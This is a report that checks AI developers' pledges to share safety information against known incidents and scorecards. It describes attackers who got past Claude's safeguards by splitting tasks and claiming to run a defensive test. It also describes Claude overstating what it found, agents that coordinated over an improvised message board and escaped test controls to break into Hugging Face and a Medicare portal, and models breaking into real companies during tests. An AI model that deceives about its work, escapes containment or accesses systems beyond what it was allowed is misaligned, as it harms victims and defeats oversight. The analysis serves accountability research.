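### What a threat report contains

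Threat reports are based on actual cases. In a typical report, the company describes a group of accounts and says who it thinks was behind them, what those people asked the model to do and how they used the results. It then assesses how much harm they caused and explains how it responded, usually by banning the accounts.

The four developers publish at different rates:

| Company | Main publications on misuse | When they appeared |
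|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reports on the accounts it has shut down | Six from February 2024 to June 2025, then another in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | General threat reports and separate reports on major cases | March, August and November 2025 |
| Google | Papers by its Threat Intelligence Group on hackers' use of AI | January and November 2025 |
| Microsoft | A yearly security report and posts about single cases | Annually, with irregular additions |

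OpenAI's Hiroshima submission lists the company's first five threat reports, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) mentions the sixth. OpenAI has published about one every three months, which is often enough to follow a trend but slow for a warning about a jailbreak that works today.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 shows how useful these reports can be. It describes how a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and extort them. The agent helped choose which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new filter for this kind of activity and passed technical indicators to the authorities. The report does not name those authorities or give the date on which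 Anthropic shared the indicators.

The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's reports with documenting how the company detected misuse and how it responded. Anthropic also publishes totals for banned accounts, appeals and requests from law enforcement. These totals help show how small a selection the case studies are, but not how serious the other cases were, because a ban for spam counts the same as a ban for writing malware.

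Some reports come from cooperation between companies. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft each published an account of five hacking groups, linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's analysts already tracked the groups, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft also announced that if it found such a group using another provider's AI service, it would promptly notify that provider and share relevant data. This commitment is more precise than any of the three sharing pledges because it includes a trigger, a recipient and a rough deadline. However, Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of how Microsoft would treat a company such as xAI.

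A report can also help a competitor that had no part in it. Google's November 2025 paper described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to an open model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba and hosted by Hugging Face, and the model generated commands for the malware to run on the victim's computer. Both companies could learn something from the paper about how attackers were using their products.

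### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The best-known threat report so far is the one Anthropic published on 13 November 2025. It described an espionage campaign that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

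The attackers got past Claude's training with a method much like the translation trick. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and they told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to attacking it. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

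| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects suspicious activity |
| Following ten days | It maps the operation and bans accounts as it finds them |
| During the investigation | It notifies affected organisations "as appropriate" and works with the authorities |
| 13 November 2025 | It publishes its account |
| 14 November 2025 | It corrects an error about the speed of the attack |

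About two months passed between detection and publication, most of it after the ten-day investigation. That delay matters little for the organisations Anthropic contacted in September, but more for everyone else. If the same group had switched to a rival's model in October, the public report would have come too late to help that rival. Only a private warning could have helped, and Anthropic had been able to send one through the FMF since March. In its account, Anthropic does not name any developer that received a warning, identify the authorities, or say how many of the 30 targets it contacted.

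Security specialists soon complained about the lack of technical detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack that a company can search for in its own records. A bank therefore could not use the report to check whether it was among the banks attacked. Some critics also suspected that the report was partly an advertisement for Claude's capabilities.

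Anthropic's correction the next day didn't address this complaint. It changed a claim of thousands of requests per second to one of thousands of requests in total, often several per second, and added no indicators.

Anthropic could reasonably defend not publishing the indicators. According to Anthropic, the attackers relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, which many security teams already know how to detect. The attackers may have abandoned their September servers by November, and publishing the addresses could have shown them how much investigators knew. Anthropic may also have shared the indicators privately with the people who most needed them.

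These points are a better reason for holding back some details in September than for leaving out all of them in November. A company can still use old addresses to search its records for a past break-in, and victims of espionage often discover break-ins this way. If the indicators did go out privately, Anthropic could have said which kinds of organisation received them and in which week, without revealing anything to the attackers.

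The report was more useful to other AI developers than to the bank. It explained how the attackers disguised their requests, with enough detail that Company B could try the same approach on its own model. The critics were right about what network defenders lacked, but Anthropic did share useful information.

### How far publication keeps a promise

A threat report fits the Hiroshima code best, because action 4 asks for public reporting. It can't replace the forum that the White House text requires. A report that explains how a safeguard failed would count towards the public transparency promised at Seoul, though the company should still share the details left out with trusted actors.

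An advantage of public reports over private channels is that nobody has to take the company's word that it shared the information. Readers can see the date, judge the detail and compare the report with what victims or journalists later reveal. A private warning may be faster and more complete, but outsiders can rarely check it in these ways.

However, the company chooses which cases to publish. It can report only misuse that it noticed, and it has good reason to prefer cases in which its own staff caught a foreign spy or a fraudster over one in which a filter failed for six months and a customer pointed it out. Readers don't know how many cases were left out, so ten published cases could be most of the serious ones or a small fraction.

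Counting reports would therefore be a poor way to measure either misuse or openness. A company that publishes 20 cases may have worse safeguards, better investigators or more users than one that publishes two. Participants in the Hiroshima process similarly told the OECD that ranking their reports could penalise honesty.

Threat reports also start from a case of misuse. When Company A's testers found the translation trick in March, nobody had yet used it to misuse a model. The company might have published the finding in a research paper or in the safety documents for its next model, but the finding would have had no obvious place in a threat report until June, when the hospital had already lost its records.

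## Checking the pledges against known incidents

Once an incident becomes public, an outsider can ask who knew about it, when they found out and whom they told. A full chronology has six dates: when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told those affected, when it told a government, when it told other developers, and when the incident became public.

The gap between event and discovery shows how well a company monitors its own systems. A sharing pledge concerns the gap between discovery and notice, which shows how readily the company shares, because nobody can pass on what they haven't noticed. Suppose the criminal attacked the hospital on 10 June, but Company A connected the attack to its model only on 1 August and warned Company B on 3 August. Company B received the warning 54 days after the attack, but 52 of those days reflect Company A's monitoring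 and only two reflect its sharing.

None of the three texts sets a deadline, so even a very long gap doesn't prove a breach, though it does weaken a company's claim to be working toward information sharing. The 2026 cases involve OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which all made both the White House and the Seoul commitments and share a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In all but one case, an AI agent broke into other people's systems without anyone asking it to. The exception is a UK AISI test in which OpenAI's model used real outside accounts and services without permission. Both kinds of behaviour fit the "dangerous or emergent capabilities" in the title of White House commitment 2.

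### OpenAI's messaging breach of 2023

An older case is a fairly clear example of slow notice. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

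OpenAI knew about the breach throughout the roughly 15 months between the staff meeting and the newspaper report. The breach involved no customer data, so OpenAI had a good reason not to alarm customers. That is a weaker reason for not telling the FBI, which can investigate a hacker's foreign ties better than a software company can.

OpenAI did not break a sharing pledge in April 2023, because it made its first one that July. Even after July, commitment 2 covered the case poorly, since stolen office messages are neither a dangerous capability nor an attempt to get round a model's safeguards. The British catalogue's wider list of reportable events did cover it, but the catalogue was not binding.

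### The 2026 cases in days

Where a company gave only a month, not an exact date, the table shows the shortest and longest possible gaps. Irregular is a testing contractor that several of the developers used.

| Case | Event | Event to developer's discovery | Discovery to notice of those affected | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 9 days (20 July) | Same day | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
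| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | 44 to 74 days (August) | 10 to 40 days (10 September) | 10 September, 84 days after the event | Late September |
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | From April | 85 to 114 days for the earliest (24 July) | 3 days (27 July) | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | Unknown | Unknown (told 29 July) | Date unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
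| OpenAI's model in UK AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 6 to 9 days (told 3 August) | Unknown | UK AISI found it itself on 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | Unknown | Unknown (told late July) | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google's models in Irregular's tests | May | Two to three months (told late July) | Date unknown | Date unknown | 18 September |

The companies' announcements give no date on which one developer directly warned another, so the table has no column for it.

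### Hugging Face: early signs and a quick call

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face again, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that they were investigating the same incident, and published its first account on 21 July (OpenAI,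 2026).

It would be hard to ask for faster notice than that. The trouble lay in the two months before. In its technical report of August, OpenAI lists several signs that it could have acted on:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
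- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took it offline and removed the agents' access.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents' messages to one another mattered.

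These signs make the discovery date debatable. The table uses 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew by 5 July, and in part by 26 May, that agents in its tests were doing things they weren't supposed to be able to do. If that knowledge counts as discovery, OpenAI had information worth sharing with other developers at least two weeks before anyone connected the agents' behavior to Hugging Face.

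OpenAI shared one part of this promptly, reporting a flaw in the compromised software to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades and know whom to contact, but they have no established way to report a finding like "our agents are cooperating to get out of their tests". The FMF was an obvious place to take that finding, but OpenAI's public statements don't show whether anyone did.

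Outside investigators have checked part of this chronology. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days working at OpenAI's premises. They had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI did not pay them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, and its timeline agrees with OpenAI's on when the attack took place. But the investigators mostly studied 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they didn't see its report before publication, so they cannot confirm when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened or whom they told.

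OpenAI's announcement of 21 July includes a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. This is close to confirmation from the recipient, although the statement gives no date for the call. OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on four other services. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly, but did not say when it had notified each one.

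### The Medicare portal: 84 days

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model got into a portal and read non-public statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it reached no personal health records. The company found out in August, when the Hugging Face affair led it to review earlier training incidents. On 10 September it e-mailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month, and on 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives these dates.

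OpenAI took more than half of the 84 days to discover the breach, even if it did so on August 1. It then took somewhere between 10 and 40 days to give notice. The exact date of discovery matters because a company that takes ten days to check its facts has a much better excuse than one that takes nearly six weeks.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explained to the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts instead of calling a minister. He didn't defend either decision, and said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

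Spending a day or two checking the facts first is sensible, since a false alarm wastes the time of people who may have real intrusions to deal with. After that, the case for waiting weakens quickly. A two-sentence first message is enough to say that an OpenAI model appears to have entered the portal on 18 June and to ask the agency to preserve its logs. Organisations routinely delete old logs, so the victim can lose evidence with each week of waiting.

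OpenAI's conduct in July also counts against the explanation. It told Hugging Face about the link on the day it found it, when it understood much less than it did by September. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and had announced it. Nobody at Services Australia was looking, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found the breach without the e-mail. Services Australia depended entirely on OpenAI's notice, yet waited longer for it than Hugging Face did. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic contacted them within three days of finding the problem.

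The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", but it is hard to call it a breach of a sharing pledge. Australia's government is not OpenAI's home government under the Seoul text, and the White House text requires only engagement with governments "as appropriate". The Hiroshima code comes closest, since an agency whose portal has been breached is surely a "relevant" authority. But the code uses "should" and sets no deadline, and OpenAI did eventually tell the agency.

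Kwon gave his most useful evidence for judging the pledges when he explained why OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to disclose. He said the company had been trying to come up with "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". If it was still looking for a standard in the summer of 2026, three years after its first pledge, its staff had no settled rule about whom to tell or how soon, and whoever handled each case had to decide.

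According to Kwon, OpenAI now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. It also monitors models in real time during training, which he said allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, a week before the hearing. If New South Wales confirms the timing, that is a large improvement, but it would come mostly from faster discovery, since a developer that takes two months to find an incident can't report it within two days of its happening.

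### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks in which developers measure how well their models can hack. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* traces the Anthropic and Meta cases and one of the OpenAI cases to Irregular's test environments. In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The developers believed the tests were sealed, but the test machines could reach the internet. Some models then targeted real companies, often treating them as part of the exercise.

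The Hugging Face, Medicare and UK AISI cases did not involve Irregular. The Hugging Face case arose in OpenAI's own test environment, and the agents escaped it on their own.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) has the fullest chronology of the group. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began the search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day, and by Friday had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On Monday it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on Thursday 30 July.

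Anthropic therefore took one week from search to publication, but the earliest incidents dated from April. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular over whether the test machines had internet access. It also admits that both companies could have checked the connections before testing began, watched the logs in real time or read the transcripts more carefully. Those are monitoring failures. Once Anthropic looked, it found the problem within two days. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular.

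OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August together with the UK AISI case, which had a different cause. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access to make the test resemble a real attack, but it hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. Its security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. UK AISI, which normally receives such notices, told OpenAI on 3 August. That took six days, twice as long as Anthropic took to notify its victims. The delay may be because UK AISI had 19 events to sort through, 17 of them involving another developer's models.

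Few dates are known in Meta's case. The company confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), which attributes the case to a configuration error. Meta wouldn't give NPR (2026) any more detail about what the model did. Irregular has said that it told the relevant developers in late July, so Meta had probably known for at least five days before confirming the hack. It is unknown when the break-in happened or when the other company heard about it, so outsiders can't judge how quickly Meta shared information. In a letter about the case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the United States needs federal disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models before something worse happens.

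Google stayed silent the longest. Its Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, at least 49 days after Irregular's report, when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports Google's position that the event did not warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the targets were real. Google compared the event to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems.

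The comparison is poor, because a company with a bug bounty has invited people to look for bugs. The rest of Google's defence is better than it may sound. None of the pledges requires a company to announce every incident publicly, and Google says it informed all three companies and federal authorities. If it did so in early August, it did most of what a sharing pledge is for. But Google hasn't dated those notices or named any recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies heard in August or in the week the newspaper called.

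### Whether one developer warned the others

All the cases in Irregular's tests shared a cause, so a warning about any one of them would have been useful to every other developer that used the contractor. It could have been as simple as advice to check that sealed tests were really sealed.

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the problem until the July review, which means no such warning could have gone out in April or May. Google's models had already broken into three companies by the time of that review, so faster sharing between developers would not have prevented those cases.

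Anthropic started its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. It found the faulty tests and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case and mentioned related incidents at other developers. Irregular says the other relevant developers also heard in late July. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, naming Irregular and urging other developers to run similar reviews. At that point, OpenAI, Meta and Google had not yet disclosed their cases in Irregular's tests.

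Warnings did reach other developers, but through publication and a contractor that several of them used, not as a result of the pledges. Anthropic's account mentions notifying Irregular, the three victims and the operators of one affected online service, but no rival developer. OpenAI's announcement of 4 August credits its information to Irregular and UK AISI and doesn't mention hearing from Anthropic. Neither text rules out a private message, which a company may well leave out of a public post. But these accounts provide no public evidence that the four developers warned one another directly about the faulty tests.

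A direct warning would probably have added little in this episode, because Irregular told its clients within days, even though the news was embarrassing for it. Irregular also knew who used its tests and could fix the fault itself. But a contractor can warn only its own clients. A developer that ran similar tests with another firm had to rely on Anthropic's post, and a contractor with stricter confidentiality terms might not have been free to mention other clients' incidents.

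A direct warning would have helped more a few weeks earlier. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped some of the controls on their tests. If it had told the other FMF members that week, Anthropic might have begun its search about two weeks sooner. Anthropic found its incidents within two days of starting to look, so its victims could have heard by mid-July. This is speculation, because a private note has less force than a public scandal and Anthropic might not have reacted to it in the same way. Still, its response to the announcement of 21 July shows that news of one developer's incidents can lead another to find its own.

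The developers might also have caught the fault by sharing routine information about their testing. The developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on test procedures and safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Four security teams were using the same contractor's tests. If any of them had asked about internet access and passed the question on to the other three, they could have discovered the confusion in spring. The published descriptions of the FMF's categories don't clearly cover this kind of routine information.

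After the incidents, OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other developers to agree on safer practices. It also said it would contribute to a paper by Irregular on how to contain such tests. Both reasonably count as working toward information sharing, and outsiders can check whether the meetings took place and the paper appeared.

### What the chronologies leave out

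This method works only on public incidents, and several of these cases nearly stayed private. A newspaper exposed the 2023 breach and got Google to confirm its own incidents. Anthropic might not have searched its records in July if OpenAI's agents had targeted an organization less alert than Hugging Face.

At the October hearing, OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents. Only a few of these organisations are publicly known. Nobody can tell whether the Medicare notice was unusually slow or typical without the dates for the others. OpenAI could publish the median number of days between discovery and notice without naming any victims.

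The method also makes companies that don't look very hard appear better. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites. Both companies may find more old incidents, each of which will add a long gap to the record, while a developer that never searches will have no such gaps. A chronology should therefore note how each incident was found, and a long gap deserves more lenient treatment if the company exposed it through its own search than if a journalist exposed it.

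Most of the dates come from the companies themselves, and a company can choose a flattering moment as its "discovery". OpenAI's choice of 20 July is defensible, but its own technical report includes details that could support an earlier date. If a company published less, outsiders would have only the date it chose.

Successful sharing is even harder to detect. If a developer warned its rivals in February about agents that escape their test environments, and one rival sealed its test machines in time to prevent a break-in, there would be no incident date to check the pledge against.

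## Scoring companies on information sharing

Researchers have also tried to score companies by the same rules, whether or not anything had gone wrong. In the most detailed attempt, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. The companies averaged 53 per cent on information sharing, but they earned most of those points by joining organisations, so the figure is easy to misread.

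### How the study worked

Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 excerpts from the eight commitments into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company received 1 if public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 if they didn't.

The researchers collected documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. They first searched by hand, then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, about what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it found. They excluded press reports and leaks. For information sharing, they also used pages from NIST and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to establish which companies belonged to which bodies.

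Two of the four authors scored everything independently and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement "substantial", which is a little generous. Two people who each awarded about half the points at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6 per cent is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. They give no separate agreement rate for the sharing indicators.

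### What earned a point

Four of the 30 indicators come from commitment 2, the White House sharing pledge:

| Indicator | Companies with the point | Share | What earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% | FMF membership (6 companies), AI Alliance membership (2), unclear (1) |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
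| Has joined a forum | 16 of 16 | 100% | Membership of the institute's consortium |
| The forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% | FMF membership (6), promises about child sexual abuse material (1) |

The written criteria for sharing with companies or governments require that the information be non-public, that it concern risks, capabilities or attempts to get round safeguards, and that the main purpose of the exchange be safety. Palantir therefore received no credit for its extensive government contracts, and Cohere received none for taking part in a US Senate forum on AI. The scorers also rejected Meta's claim that it had kept the commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. They were right to reject it, because commitment 6 already covers public reports, and commitment 2 would add little if the same documents satisfied both.

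The scorers were much more lenient about membership. They gave Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI the point for sharing with other companies because all six belong to the FMF, "which facilitates information-sharing among companies". The appendix lists nothing that any of them shared. IBM and Salesforce got the same point for belonging to the AI Alliance, a group of AI developers, researchers and users that promotes open development. The appendix gives no evidence that the alliance's members exchange private warnings. Yet the scorers denied Inflection the point for its work with the Partnership on AI because that work didn't appear to involve private sharing between companies.

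The ninth company is Scale AI, which may have received its point by mistake. It has the point in the paper's overall chart but not in the appendix, where the reason given is that its partnerships are commercial. That reasoning follows the criteria, so the right count is probably eight of 16, or 50 per cent.

All 16 companies met the indicator for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. Of the four indicators, only this one tests the firm duty in commitment 2. The scorers did not treat membership as evidence of anything more because they found no sign that companies shared non-public information through the consortium.

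### Rescoring under a stricter rule

Suppose a company earns a sharing point only if there is public evidence of a specific, non-public exchange by the end of 2024, with a known sender, recipient and subject. The point for joining a forum doesn't change, because that indicator measures only whether the company joined.

All nine points for sharing with other companies are lost, because membership doesn't identify an exchange. The seven points for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks are lost too. The FMF had run trial briefings by then, but they covered material that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. Stability AI's promises about sharing information on child sexual abuse material don't count as exchanges either.

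Anthropic and OpenAI keep their points for sharing with government, but the study should cite better evidence for them. The August 2024 agreements it cites allowed testing but don't show that any took place. The joint American and British test reports from later that year confirm that each company provided a model for testing.

| Companies | Sharing score in the study | Under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
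| Anthropic, OpenAI | 100% | 50% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 75% | 25% |
| IBM, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 50% | 25% |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 53% | 28% |

The total falls from 34 of 64 possible points to 18. Of those 18 points, 16 are for joining the consortium, and only the other two are evidence that any information was shared. Fourteen companies now tie. FMF members still lead the other signatories, but by 33 per cent to 25 per cent instead of 83 per cent to 35 per cent.

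Joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI against five state-linked hacking groups could also count. Both companies published accounts of it in February 2024, so the subject and the two parties are known. The study's criteria exclude sharing through commercial partnerships, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. But the work was for security, so a reasonable scorer might give both companies the point. OpenAI would then have 75 per cent and Microsoft 50 per cent, and the average would rise to 31 per cent.

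The stricter rule shows how little of the original 53 per cent depended on evidence of sharing. It isn't a better measure of how companies behaved, because it gives a higher score to a company that publicises its exchanges than to one that keeps them confidential. The lower average doesn't mean companies shared half as much as the study found.

### What the company-to-company points measured

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, more than two months after the study's cut-off date, so none of the study's points for sharing between companies can reflect that agreement.

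For those six companies, the indicator therefore measured whether a company belonged to an organisation that was preparing to share. Membership is still relevant, because Commitment 2 asks companies only to "work toward" sharing, and helping to pay for the FMF while it drafted an agreement is a fair example of that. But the label "information sharing with companies" could mislead readers into concluding that 56 per cent of the signatories had shared something with their competitors, and the study has no evidence that they had.

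If Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise today, the same six companies would probably score 1 again, but for much better reasons. The unchanged score would not reflect that they have since signed an agreement and, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, used it.

FMF members also did better across all eight commitments, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other signatories. Some of that gap is circular, because membership alone gave each of them two of the 30 points, but the gap is still about 30 percentage points without those two indicators.

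### What a zero means

A zero means that the search found too little public evidence of sharing, not that the company shared nothing. Google got a zero for sharing with government because its documents mentioned conferences and other meetings but didn't make clear whether it had disclosed anything non-public at them. Even if Google privately briefed officials every month in 2024, it got the same score as a company that never contacted them. A zero can also result from a poor search, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies often take documents down or bury them deep in their websites.

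The scores can even rank two companies the wrong way round. Suppose Company A isn't in the FMF but e-mails the translation trick to five competitors and keeps the message confidential. It gets a 0 for sharing with other companies, while Company B, an FMF member that reads every warning but never sends one, gets a 1.

Wang and colleagues know that their method can miss private compliance, but they defend it on several grounds. The companies made these promises publicly and prominently, and have spoken in favour of transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them by what they disclose. The method also treats the companies equally, because each controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Most of the companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Wang and colleagues cite, as a good example, a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments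 and what it has done about each.

This defence is strong for red-teaming or watermarking, where the company owns the information and can publish it when it likes. It is weaker for sharing, because the other party to an exchange may insist on secrecy. Even then, a company can usually disclose that an exchange took place, so one that doesn't has little cause to complain about a zero. The fairest reading of a zero is that the company has not publicly accounted for its promise, whether or not it kept it.

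### Asking the companies

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review tried the simpler method of asking the companies. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine contacted the seven original signatories about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. Outside researchers commented on the results. The magazine found that companies had taken real steps on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research. It found less evidence of progress on information sharing, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

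Asking a company has a big advantage over searching documents because the company can mention an exchange it has never written about. But the company also picks the examples, and a journalist usually can't check them. Inflection's silence is no more informative than a zero in the later study.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so finding little evidence of sharing with both is more informative than either result alone. A well-known magazine invited six companies to describe their best examples a year after they made the promise, and their answers on information sharing were still among the thinner ones. But both methods depend on what companies are willing to tell outsiders, so neither could detect exchanges that all the parties wanted to keep secret.

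Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another review on the same anniversary, called adherence to the commitments as a whole "patchy".

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known current scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each area they know well, and the index averages their grades.

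| Company | Information-sharing grade | Signed White House | Signed Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | Yes (as Google) | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No | No |
| xAI | D | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | D- | No | Yes |

Mistral, which made the Seoul commitments, has the same grade as DeepSeek, which made neither set of commitments. Amazon and Microsoft are not graded, although both belong to the FMF and signed both sets.

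The index uses "information sharing" to mean openness in general, so these grades are less informative about the sharing pledges than the heading suggests. The area's ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice, how it lobbies on safety laws, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Another covers the Hiroshima questionnaire. Only one, "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications", deals directly with telling governments and other developers about incidents, and it counts public commitments and frameworks as well as a company's record.

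Readers can't work out a grade for that one indicator from the published result, because the experts grade the whole area at once, decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and keep their individual grades confidential. One expert might have given incident reporting half the weight and another almost none. OpenAI got a B- even though the same edition recommends that it commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Wang and colleagues used cruder, binary scores, but they published all 480 with their reasons, so anyone can dispute a score or apply a different rule.

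The index draws on more kinds of evidence than the 2025 study, including investigative journalism, which that study excluded, and a survey of companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. The survey's main headings are whistleblowing, outside testing before release, models that companies use internally, and safety practices and teams. None is devoted to incidents or to warnings between companies, so the institute made little use of its best opportunity to ask about private sharing.

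The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims, has to assume that official reports are true, and finds it hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. The last problem also affects a score of zero in the 2025 study, and a letter grade makes it harder to see.

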